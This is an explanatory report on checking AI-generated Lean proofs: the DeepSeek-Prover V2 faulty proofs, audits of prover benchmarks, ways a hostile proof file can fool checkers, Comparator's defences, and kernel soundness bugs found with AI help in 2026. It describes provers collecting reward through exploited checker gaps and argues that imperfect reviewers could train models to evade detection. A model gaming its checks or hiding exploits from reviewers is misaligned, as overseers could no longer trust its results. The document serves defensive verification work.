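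Readers noticed a problem within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean forum, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs in the appendix seemed to establish nothing of substance. Jason Rute added that one of them hardly used its theorem's assumptions. Another member reran all the released solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems, and found nothing wrong until a colleague pointed to an incomplete one. The rerun had missed it because Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, gave no warning. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar doubts about the PutnamBench proofs.

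On 2 May, Zhu reduced the faulty proofs to a short example in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025). The proofs all used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a way to finish a goal. When the search fails, the tactic fills the gap with a "sorry", which normally triggers a warning. In these proofs a second error occurred, and Lean 4.9.0 then displayed neither the error nor the warning and stopped before passing the theorem to the kernel. DeepSeek's software received no error or warning, so it counted the proofs as successes.

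Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classed this as a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug. Lean had never added the false theorem to its environment, the store of definitions and theorems available to later proofs, so nobody could have derived anything from it. A change in version 4.13.0 had already fixed the original fault. Zhu found a related case that still affected the current version, and the developers had fixed it by 5 May, for release in version 4.20.0.

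Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three bad proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench, and identified which routine checks would have exposed them. Recompiling the files would have missed them. Running lean4checker alone would have missed them too, because it sends stored theorems through the kernel again and these theorems had not been stored. Requesting the theorem's axioms would have exposed the fault, but only through an error message that no such theorem existed. Rob Lewis's program for grading students' homework also caught the fault, because it checks that each assigned theorem is in the submission. *SafeVerify*, which has a version adapted to DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions, makes the same check. It also sends each theorem through the kernel again and rejects any that use axioms beyond the standard three.

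On the forum, Rute first described the case as an AI exploiting a bug in Lean, but Patrick Massot replied that the main bug was in a pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the theorem. The distinction makes little difference for training, because the reward depended on whether the whole pipeline accepted the proof.

Training plausibly reinforced the trick, but this has not been established. Ren and colleagues attributed the pattern to reinforcement learning, and they found it often in the smaller model's proofs but not in the larger one's. However, Rute wondered why a model that had learned to "solve" anything this way rarely did so. Only one of the released miniF2F solutions contained the search tactic. Training records could show when the pattern first appeared and how quickly it spread.

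The later audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, also suggests that the problem was rare on miniF2F. It found no use of "sorry" in 635 released proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina. DeepSeek's prover produced 438 of them, one fewer than the number of solutions Ren and colleagues had reported, so DeepSeek may have withdrawn the faulty one.

### An audit of every accepted proof

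Results on PutnamBench are less reassuring. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compared two ways of using DeepSeek's smaller model, Goedel-Prover-V2 and a Kimina model without further training. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes a fixed number of separate proofs. In Monte Carlo tree search, it also proposes intermediate goals, and the search returns more often to goals that have scored well. The score combines a language model's rating of the goal with the share of proof attempts that Lean compiled. Proofs that Lean accepts by accident can therefore steer the search, even though the model doesn't change.

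Vamshi and Yang had Lean print the theorem's axioms for every proof that compiled, across the three models and four benchmarks. They discounted a proof only if the list contained sorryAx, the axiom behind "sorry". If a proof also contained the pattern known from the DeepSeek case, they removed the pattern and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled. They used Lean 4.15.0, in which these theorems do enter the environment, so the list of axioms reveals the gap that the standard scan for "sorry" had missed.

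DeepSeek's smaller model produced these results on the 659 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With whole-proof sampling, making four times as many attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of the five remained after the audit. The unaudited scores therefore greatly overstated the benefit of extra computing time.

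Tree search produced more false proofs than sampling, but also more genuine ones. At 128 attempts, 43% of the proofs from tree search were false, compared with 44% from sampling. The counts therefore don't show that tree search favours false proofs over genuine ones, and Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the false proofs to it. Each count also comes from a single run.

The DeepSeek model wrote all the removed proofs, all for PutnamBench problems. On one of the two physics benchmarks, the model tried the known pattern on only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model was too unfamiliar with the physics material to write the surrounding proof that the trick needs.

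Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek case that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim. Goedel and Kimina also trained on Lean's verdicts, yet the audit found no sorryAx in either model's proofs. Some loopholes may be too rare for training to reach. But the audit could have missed other exploits, since a proof that used a flaw in the kernel might show only the standard axioms.

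Other loopholes don't require a bug. Benchmark authors often write "sorry" in place of the proof they want a prover to find, so the prover can collect the reward by citing the unproved statement itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using proof_wanted instead, a keyword that records the statement without letting other proofs cite it.

### Flaws found on request, in training and for deception

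Reports about AI and proof checkers often conflate three kinds of event, and the evidence for each differs. It is clearest for flaws that researchers find by asking a model to look for them. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could have used the bug to get any false theorem accepted. The notes add that such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to do this, and that the recommended procedure with comparator was unaffected. This case shows that a current model can help an expert find a deep flaw, but not whether a prover would use one unprompted.

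The DeepSeek case is the main evidence about flaws that a model encounters in training, although, as already mentioned, it leaves a gap about how the habit arose. OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but it is unclear whether its staff found all of them deliberately or some turned up while a model was training.

Deliberate deception has the least evidence. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in 2026 exploited a kernel bug, but a developer published it as part of a company launch, and reviewers could see that the proof was a cheat. The DeepSeek proofs misled the model's developers, but nothing suggests that anyone intended this. A commenter in Rute's discussion observed that training does not distinguish an exploit from a correct proof, since both earn the reward.

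### A bet on 48 hours of expert attention

In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a false AI-generated proof would fool experts within a year. The answer is yes only if someone publishes a Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and they take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

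The researcher who bet on yes expects companies to invest heavily in machine-checked proof, which is attractive for training models because software can score every answer. He also argues that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and that models are becoming more capable. His experience in computer security makes him doubt that defenders can foresee every attack. Some past attacks exploited physical effects in memory chips that no software model included.

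The Lean programmer who bet on no accepts much of this. He expects AI systems to find more soundness bugs and to use them. His case is that experts will notice quickly:

- To interfere with how Lean processes a file, code has to call distinctive functions, and reviewers can often find these with a text search.
- Comparator passes the finished proof to the checker as plain data that cannot run code, so reviewers can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it.
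- A fake that passes one check often fails another. When someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary Lean source, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

The DeepSeek case slightly supports his view, since readers reported a problem within a day and had isolated the fault by the next. But those proofs were short, and two of them appeared in an appendix, where the oddity was easy to see. An exploit hidden among millions of lines would be harder to find, which is one of the worries he names.

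He also concedes that he has said little about wrong statements, which seem more likely to lead to a yes. None of his methods for inspecting a proof can reveal that a correct proof establishes the wrong theorem. Careful reviewers can miss such errors, as the Annals dataset showed. A claimed solution to a famous problem would attract more scrutiny than that dataset did, especially if its statement were short. The risk is greater for a result that depends on many new definitions.

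### Whether a weak checker teaches deception

The two bettors also worry that if a company rewards a model for getting past both a proof checker and the AI systems that monitor it, the model may learn to deceive reviewers in general, including people.

The DeepSeek case makes it plausible that training can reinforce an exploit, which is the first step of this argument. It does not support the second step, that the model learns to hide what it is doing, because the faulty proofs contained the search tactic in plain view and people who read them soon became suspicious.

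An imperfect reviewer could add the missing pressure to evade detection. Suppose a model writes 1,000 exploiting proofs and an automated reviewer catches 990. Only the other ten earn a reward, so training favours whatever made them hard to detect. If this continues, the reviewer's catch rate will fall below 99%, for the same reason that the checker's error rate rose in the earlier calculation. Experiments would have to test whether skill at evading this reviewer carries over to human readers or to other tasks.

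The reviewer is still useful, but once developers include it in the reward, they can no longer rely on its original catch rate. They can keep another check out of training and use it only to audit samples. They can also make the checks strict from the start, so that the model has no opportunity to learn exploits. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification in the reward. The commenter in Rute's discussion gives the same advice and accepts that it will slow training. Otherwise, a laboratory may discover the flaw only after using much of its computing budget on a model that has learned to exploit it.

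## Accepting a proof from an untrusted source

Suppose the league secretary offers a prize for a proof that sumBelow gives the right total, and a stranger sends in a Lean file. The file compiles without errors or warnings, and the editor shows its check marks beside the theorem. These signs would usually be enough if the file came from an honest colleague, and The Lean Language Reference recommends the check marks for everyday work. They are weak evidence if the file comes from a stranger, or from a prover whose training rewarded anything that passed. Lean runs the file's code before it shows any marks, and that code can affect what the secretary sees.

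### How a file that compiles can mislead

Metaprograms in a proof file can do whatever the user's account allows. A metaprogram that replaced the Lean installation would make every later check on that machine worthless. The defence is to build the file in a sandbox and do the final check outside it, ideally on a machine that has never run the file.

A file can also change how Lean interprets a statement. The prize theorem is 2 × sumBelow(n) = n × (n − 1), and Lean looks up the meaning of "×" in a set of rules that any file can extend. If the stranger's file adds a rule that makes "×" return 0 for all natural numbers, the theorem reduces to 0 = 0, though its text is unchanged. Paranoia, a tool listed on Reservoir, offers a crude defence by searching the source text and rejecting files that contain phrases such as "local notation" and "local instance", which introduce such rules. Legitimate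 files use these phrases too, so Paranoia lets the user permit particular patterns. The secretary gets better protection by writing the theorem in a separate file and having a program compare the explicit terms that Lean produces from the two versions.

Asking Lean to display the theorem again may not help, because the printer can use the same misleading notation. Freek Wiedijk called a proof assistant Pollack-inconsistent if it can prove one statement and display it as a different, false one. He named the fault after Pollack, who complained that people overlook the printer, and found it in many systems. He proposed that the system parse its own printed output and print more explicitly if the result differs from the original formula.

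A false axiom can be in any file that the proof imports. Lean's list of axioms will include it if the list is genuine.

Lean stores each compiled file so that other files can import it without recompiling it. Code in the stranger's file could use low-level functions to store a theorem that the kernel never checked, or overwrite the stored copy of a library. lean4checker runs the stored theorems through the kernel. It also catches accidental bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for instance when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. However, it relies on the stored files being well formed, so an attacker could craft an invalid file to attack lean4checker. For a public library, a user can also compare the stored files byte by byte with the official copies.

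Finally, a file can print a misleading report. In the work on spacecraft controllers, a proof file could forge its axiom report this way, because a build report is only text and the file under test can print text too. In the published design, Jain and colleagues use an independent audit that rejects any proof with an unfinished step or an axiom beyond the standard three. To resist forgery, such an audit has to work out the list of axioms from the proof itself, in a process that the file's code can't reach.

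### Native evaluation and a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In native evaluation, Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom instead of having the kernel unfold the logical definitions. The compiled code may include a library author's hand-written replacement for a definition, and Lean doesn't require a proof that the two always agree.

The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside established tactics, because they call fixed code that people have vetted. In other uses, any mismatch between a definition and its compiled version can allow a proof of a false statement.

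*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a flaw that the company's researchers found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The flaw was in a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returns an empty piece, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Evaluating the definition therefore proved that the piece was empty, while running the compiled code proved that the same piece contained words. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean showed its check marks beside the result.

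The flaw affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. A Lean contributor proposed a fix for the unsafe memory use about 90 minutes after the report, and the developers merged it about 90 minutes later. Another contributor removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the code five days after the report, and version 4.34.0 includes the fixes.

Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Besides the three standard axioms, the theorem's axiom list included a fourth entry for the compiled result, so a reader who requested the list would have seen the problem even though the check marks did not show it. The repair covers one function, and similar disagreements may exist elsewhere in Lean or in the libraries. The simplest policy for proofs from an untrusted source is to reject any that use native evaluation.

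### Comparator, step by step

The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, wrote Comparator for mathematics competitions between AI systems. It combines most of the defences above. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a run goes as follows:

1. The user writes a challenge file. It contains the statement of the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and imports only trusted libraries. A settings file names the theorems to check and the axioms to permit.
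2. Comparator builds the challenge and exports it as a plain list of definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. It builds the stranger's file, called the solution, in a sandbox. Code in the sandbox can read the whole file system, but can write only to the project's build directory and to device files.
4. It exports the solution to the same kind of list, again in a sandbox. The list is inert, meaning that a program can read it without running any of the stranger's code.
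5. Outside the sandbox, it checks that every definition behind the challenge's statement is the same in the solution. This includes built-in definitions that the kernel treats specially, such as addition of natural numbers.
6. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
7. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel. The user can have it run a second kernel as well, such as nanoda, which a programmer wrote separately in the language Rust.

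The stranger's false rule for "×" would fail at step 5, because the explicit terms would differ. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail at step 6, and a theorem that bypassed the kernel would fail at step 7. Forged messages would have no effect, because Comparator bases its result on the exported lists.

Comparator avoids loading Lean's stored build files in its own process, because Lean copies them straight into memory, which a sophisticated attacker could exploit. It does run the kernel in its own process. The developers accept this because the worst outcome at that stage is that the kernel wrongly accepts a proof, which could also happen in a separate process.

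The verdict still depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What breaks if it fails |
|---|---|
| The challenge states the theorem the user has in mind | Comparator correctly approves a proof of the wrong theorem |
| The challenge's imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy | A changed definition can enter both files, so the comparison finds no difference |
| Nobody has compiled the solution on this machine before | The solution's code may already have altered the challenge |
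| The sandbox holds, which also requires a sound operating system and hardware | The solution's code can alter the challenge, the tools or the verdict |
| The user runs Comparator from an ordinary account, not an administrator's | Hostile code may have the rights it needs to get round the restrictions |
| The exporter translates the challenge correctly | The solution may have to match a different or weaker statement |
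| Comparator itself works correctly | It may miss a difference, overlook an axiom or misreport the result |
| Lean's kernel is correct or, if the user also runs nanoda, at least one of the two is | A false proof can pass, as kernel bugs found in 2026 showed |
| Lean's logic is consistent | Even a perfect kernel would accept proofs of false statements |

A faulty export of the challenge is much more dangerous than a faulty export of the solution, because an error in the challenge changes the target. The kernel checks whatever the exporter produces for the solution, and Comparator compares the solution's statement with the target.

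Until Linux 7.1 fixes a vulnerability in the sandbox program, Reservoir recommends starting Comparator with a command that guards against it. Users can also avoid relying on the sandbox by obtaining the solution already built, since Comparator then does not need to run the solution's code.

Developers whose computers don't support the sandbox can replace it with a stand-in that offers no protection. Reservoir has the log of one such run, for a project on prime numbers. The log contains repeated warnings that the sandbox is not real, but it still ends with "Your solution is okay!", so a reader can't tell from the last line alone whether the sandbox was on.

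Comparator also can't determine whether an answer supplied by the solver is acceptable. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by having the solver supply X and prove "the Riemann Hypothesis holds if and only if X". The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the statement trivial. This answer passes Comparator's checks because it has the right type and uses no forbidden axioms, and the kernel accepts the proof. The developers therefore require a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

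### What simpler tools leave out

lean4checker needs no challenge file, so it can run automatically every time a project changes. The Lean Language Reference recommends this both to catch bugs and to deter simple attacks. But lean4checker doesn't know which theorem the reader wanted. If the stranger's file proves 0 = 0 under a misleading notation, the stored proof is valid and lean4checker accepts it.

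SafeVerify closes this gap by comparing two compiled files, a reference and a submission. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used it for some of its entries, according to Reservoir. Compiling the submission beforehand runs its code, so SafeVerify is only as safe as the environment used for compilation. It suits a benchmark whose organisers already run every submission in isolation.

Rocq needs an equivalent check. ProsaBuddy, by Liu and colleagues, accepts a submitted proof of the target lemma only if it passes an audit. Successful compilation doesn't show that a proof is finished, because Rocq also compiles the agents' skeleton proofs. Checking that the target is unchanged is harder than in the secretary's case because Prosa's lemmas depend on so many definitions. ProsaBuddy's audit mainly has to catch mistakes and shortcuts by agents that the user chose to run. A Rocq user checking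 a hostile file would also need a sandbox and the separate recheck without plugins that ANSSI and Inria require.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

In December 2025, in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute urged the Lean community to prepare for claims about famous theorems. He asked for challenge files that import nothing beyond Mathlib, and for hard testing of Comparator before anyone needed it. Eleven months later Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and reports that Alpöge admitted he did not fully understand some of the methods, which lie outside his field. Mathematicians could hardly have relied on a conventional manuscript whose author said that, but a proof checker runs the same checks whether or not the author understands the proof.

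The statement was the easiest part to check because it was short and Alpöge had not written it. It belongs to Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

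Mathematicians already knew that the negative even numbers are zeros of ζ. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must return something for every input, including 1, where ζ has no value. Alpöge's library proves four further theorems, including the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions, which generalise the zeta function.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the statement and the proof correct. Volunteers had written a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement on its own. Two separate tools, Comparator and the con-leche checker's comparison mode, confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement.

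Two mathematicians published detailed records of their checks. Sutherland (2026) posted *RH Lean proof* from MIT on the day of the announcement, and Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* from the University of Waterloo a day later.

| Check of the original proof | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others | No errors |
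| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Only the standard three |
| Send every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | Sutherland, Rubinstein | All accepted |
| Check every compiled file with the separate kernel lean4lean | Sutherland | All accepted, five of them after he raised a limit on computing steps |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads in Sutherland's run |
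| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Sutherland | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Compare all five statements with the challenge, using con-leche | Sutherland | All match |
| Check the exported proof with Lean's own kernel | Sutherland | Still running on 22 November |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | Sutherland | Statements and axioms passed in one run; kernels still running on 22 November |

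The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had examined the exported proof, but according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's run of that check was still going a day later. Another volunteer may have finished first, or the statement may have counted the check of the compiled files, which Lean's kernel had completed. Either way, Lean's kernel had accepted every compiled file, and nanoda and con-leche had accepted the full export. Checking the export with Lean's kernel is slow because the kernel can use only one processor thread for it, and the export unpacks to about 62 gigabytes.

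In two other entries in Sutherland's table, the versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, that come with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. This is neither a rejection nor evidence for the proof. The newer con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof.

Several of the checks address specific ways a file can mislead. Sutherland built the library with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the flaw that Trail of Bits had found. The proof could not have relied on this flaw, because native evaluation would have added an entry to the list of axioms. He compared 8,322 stored Mathlib files and 378 others with the official copies and found them identical, so the library had not altered the definitions it relied on. His export of the challenge also matched one published by a separate project, so hostile code on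 his machine is unlikely to have changed the target.

Dozens of people compiled the 17 million unread lines, which meant running a stranger's code. They all obtained the same export file, which rules out a fault on one person's machine but not hostile code, since that could have produced the same altered file everywhere. The export itself gives stronger protection because it is data that is not executed. Sutherland published it, so anyone with a large enough computer can check it without building the library. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the communities' statement in full, including the point that the checkers worked on this export, where malicious code in the source could not affect them.

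Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that found the proof. An agent that runs the commands and reports the results comes between the checker and the reader, and a learned component in that position should be audited. Nothing suggests that the agent misreported anything. Both published logs, and Rubinstein published his scripts, so others can repeat the runs without the agent. The many independent compilations also reduce the worry, but a reader who has only the published tables is relying on the agent's report.

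Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs at once. This overlooks possible errors in the theorem's statement, which the programs take as given. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, every kernel could be correct and the Riemann Hypothesis would remain open. Experts had examined the definition before the proof existed. According to Head Topics, Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test because a faulty definition would probably make at least one of those proofs fail.

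On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, which would take about 21 hours to read at one line a second. It also made the complete procedure practical. Rubinstein ran Comparator in full, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof: Lean's own in two settings, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. His computing cluster doesn't allow Comparator's sandbox, so he ran it without one, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. Accepting the five theorems therefore no longer depends on the unfinished checks of the original proof.

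The mathematical explanation is less far along. Rubinstein has been writing a conventional account of the proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean source, with separate machine checks for two of the main implications. In TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*, the number theorist James Maynard points out that establishing that a theorem is true does not explain why.

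The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication.

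## Errors in proof kernels and what a second checker adds

Six kernels accepted the compact proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, counting Lean's own kernel once for each of its two settings. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on how often kernels make errors and whether they make them on the same proofs. Evidence on both points emerged in the summer of 2026.

### The record before the AI searches

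Proof assistants have a history of soundness bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of theirs, and the researchers who verified a type checker for the system wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year. Isabelle's main logic is much simpler, but it has had problems too. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that a user could define a constant in terms of a type and the type in terms of the constant, then use this circle to prove a false statement. They also worked out a rule that excludes such circles. Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, that someone may find a monstrous new bug tomorrow.

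Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few bugs relevant to soundness in Lean in the many years before 2026. By his account, AI models then became very good at finding bugs, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

The number of known bugs in a program depends on how hard people have looked for them as well as on how good the program is. Metamath is a proof system designed to be as simple as possible in theory, and its verifiers do little more than move symbols around. A commenter in a forum thread started by RebelPotato still found soundness bugs in a couple of major Metamath verifiers, and attributes this to how few people use the system or read the code. Lean's short list of known bugs before 2026 may likewise reflect a lack of searching, and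 its longer list afterwards doesn't show that the kernel got worse.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it in almost a century.

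On 25 July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker, accepted it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar had found a kernel bug and was cheekily using it to help launch his company, whose work relies on Candle, a verified proof checker he co-wrote.

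*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' postmortem, which describes what happened next. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False, a statement that implies every other statement and can't be proved in a consistent logic. He reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. The repaired version, Lean 4.32.2, came out the same day.

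The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a sports league might consist of divisions, each with a name and a list of smaller divisions. Division is a nested inductive type, because its definition uses it inside another type, the list. To derive a rule for induction over divisions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands for "list of divisions" and works out the rules for the two types together.

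Some container types have a phantom parameter, a parameter that none of their fields mentions. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it omitted phantom parameters, so it never type-checked the arguments the user had supplied for them. An ill-formed argument could lead to a proof of False. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments.

Typing such a definition in the usual way produces an error, because the elaborator checks the argument before the definition reaches the kernel. Only a metaprogram that sends the definition directly to the kernel can trigger the bug. According to the postmortem, the bug is a mistake in the implementation, not a gap in the theory behind Lean's logic.

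nanoda did not have this bug, since it checked the neglected position. But it had an unrelated one. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited nanoda's bug in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Lean's kernel accepted the proof because it didn't look there, and nanoda accepted it because it looked and missed the error.

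Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested instead that both bugs surfaced around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

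A third checker might not have helped. The lean4lean checker, which Mario Carneiro and others are writing in Lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's.

### The soundness bugs that Lean fixed in eight weeks

The Collatz bug was the second in a series. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, four Lean releases fixed eight confirmed soundness bugs and a possible ninth. The table combines information from their release notes and the postmortem. Two rows mention a free variable, which is a variable that nothing in the surrounding expression introduces.

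| Fixed in | Kind of flaw | Found by | Can ordinary source trigger it? | Affects Comparator? | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Kernel accepted free variables in one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No | Not stated |
| 4.32.2 | Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types (the Collatz bug) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | No | Yes | lean4lean shared it; nanoda did not |
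| 4.33.0 | Kernel did not recognise some types as possible propositions | Not named | Not stated | Yes | nanoda apparently did not share it |
| 4.33.0 | A user's names could clash with names the kernel generates | Not named | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| 4.33.0 | Fault in the module system | Not named | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| 4.33.0 | Further missing checks on free variables (possible bug) | Not named | Not stated | No | Not stated |
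| 4.34.0 | Equality test depended on the order of questions | OpenAI's internal models | No | Not stated | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 4.34.0 | Data could be extracted from a proof | OpenAI's internal models | No | Not stated | nanoda shared it; lean4lean probably did not |
| 4.34.0 | Overflow of a counter in Lean's runtime | OpenAI's internal models | No | Not stated | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

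A bug affects Comparator only if it survives the export. The bug in version 4.32.1 does not, because it needs a metaprogram running alongside the kernel (Lean, 2026). The Collatz bug does, and it works even against Comparator, according to the 4.32.2 notes (Lean, 2026), which urge anyone who has to handle malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. For bugs that survive the export, the 4.33.0 notes (Lean, 2026) advise running an external checker such as nanoda alongside Lean's kernel. The table says nanoda "apparently" did not share the third flaw because this is inferred from that advice.

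Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three errors, which are quite different from one another. According to the 4.34.0 notes from Lean (2026), only a deliberately constructed input triggers each one, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not to a team that only compiles its own code.

The first involved the kernel's test of whether two terms are equal up to computation. The test never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. It may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal. After the first two tests, a, b and c were in one group, so a later test of a and c succeeded. That result is correct, but the same test could have failed before the terms were grouped. A crafted definition used this inconsistency to obtain an induction rule whose type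 disagreed with the way it computes, and from that a proof of False. An OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from this flaw. The kernel now stores each pair of terms separately.

The second involved Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. Because of this rule, the kernel must not let a term extract data from a proof, since two "equal" proofs could then yield different numbers. Before allowing an extraction, the kernel checks whether the value is a proof. When it couldn't work out enough about the value's type to decide, it treated the value as not being a proof and allowed the extraction. The kernel now rejects the term in such cases.

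The third was in Lean's runtime, not in the checking code. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an input could push the 32-bit counter past its maximum and back round to a small number. The runtime would then free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could extend this into a proof of False. The counter now stays at its maximum once it gets there.

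The developers also added checks that fix no known bug. The kernel now type-checks the induction rules it generates. It limits each number it computes to 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit. Lean also requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, its library for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could produce unsound results in rare cases.

People directed all of the AI searches whose origin is known. In December, Breitner still considered it a theoretical worry that an agent might exploit a kernel bug because finding a real proof is harder. He had seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky, but no agent that tried to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is one developer's experience of public cases, and he might not hear about exploits that turned up while a company was training a model.

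### What a second checker buys

The usual argument for a second checker is that it will have different bugs from the first. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The size of the benefit depends on how rare shared bugs are.

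Let A be the event that the first checker has a flaw that would let a false proof through, and let B be the same event for the second. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose each checker has a 1% chance of such a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both checkers are flawed is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if the second checker's chance rises to 10% when the first is flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000. The second checker then cuts the risk by a factor of 10 instead of 100. A third checker may add even less. If it has a 50% chance of a flaw when the other two are flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 if the flaws were independent.

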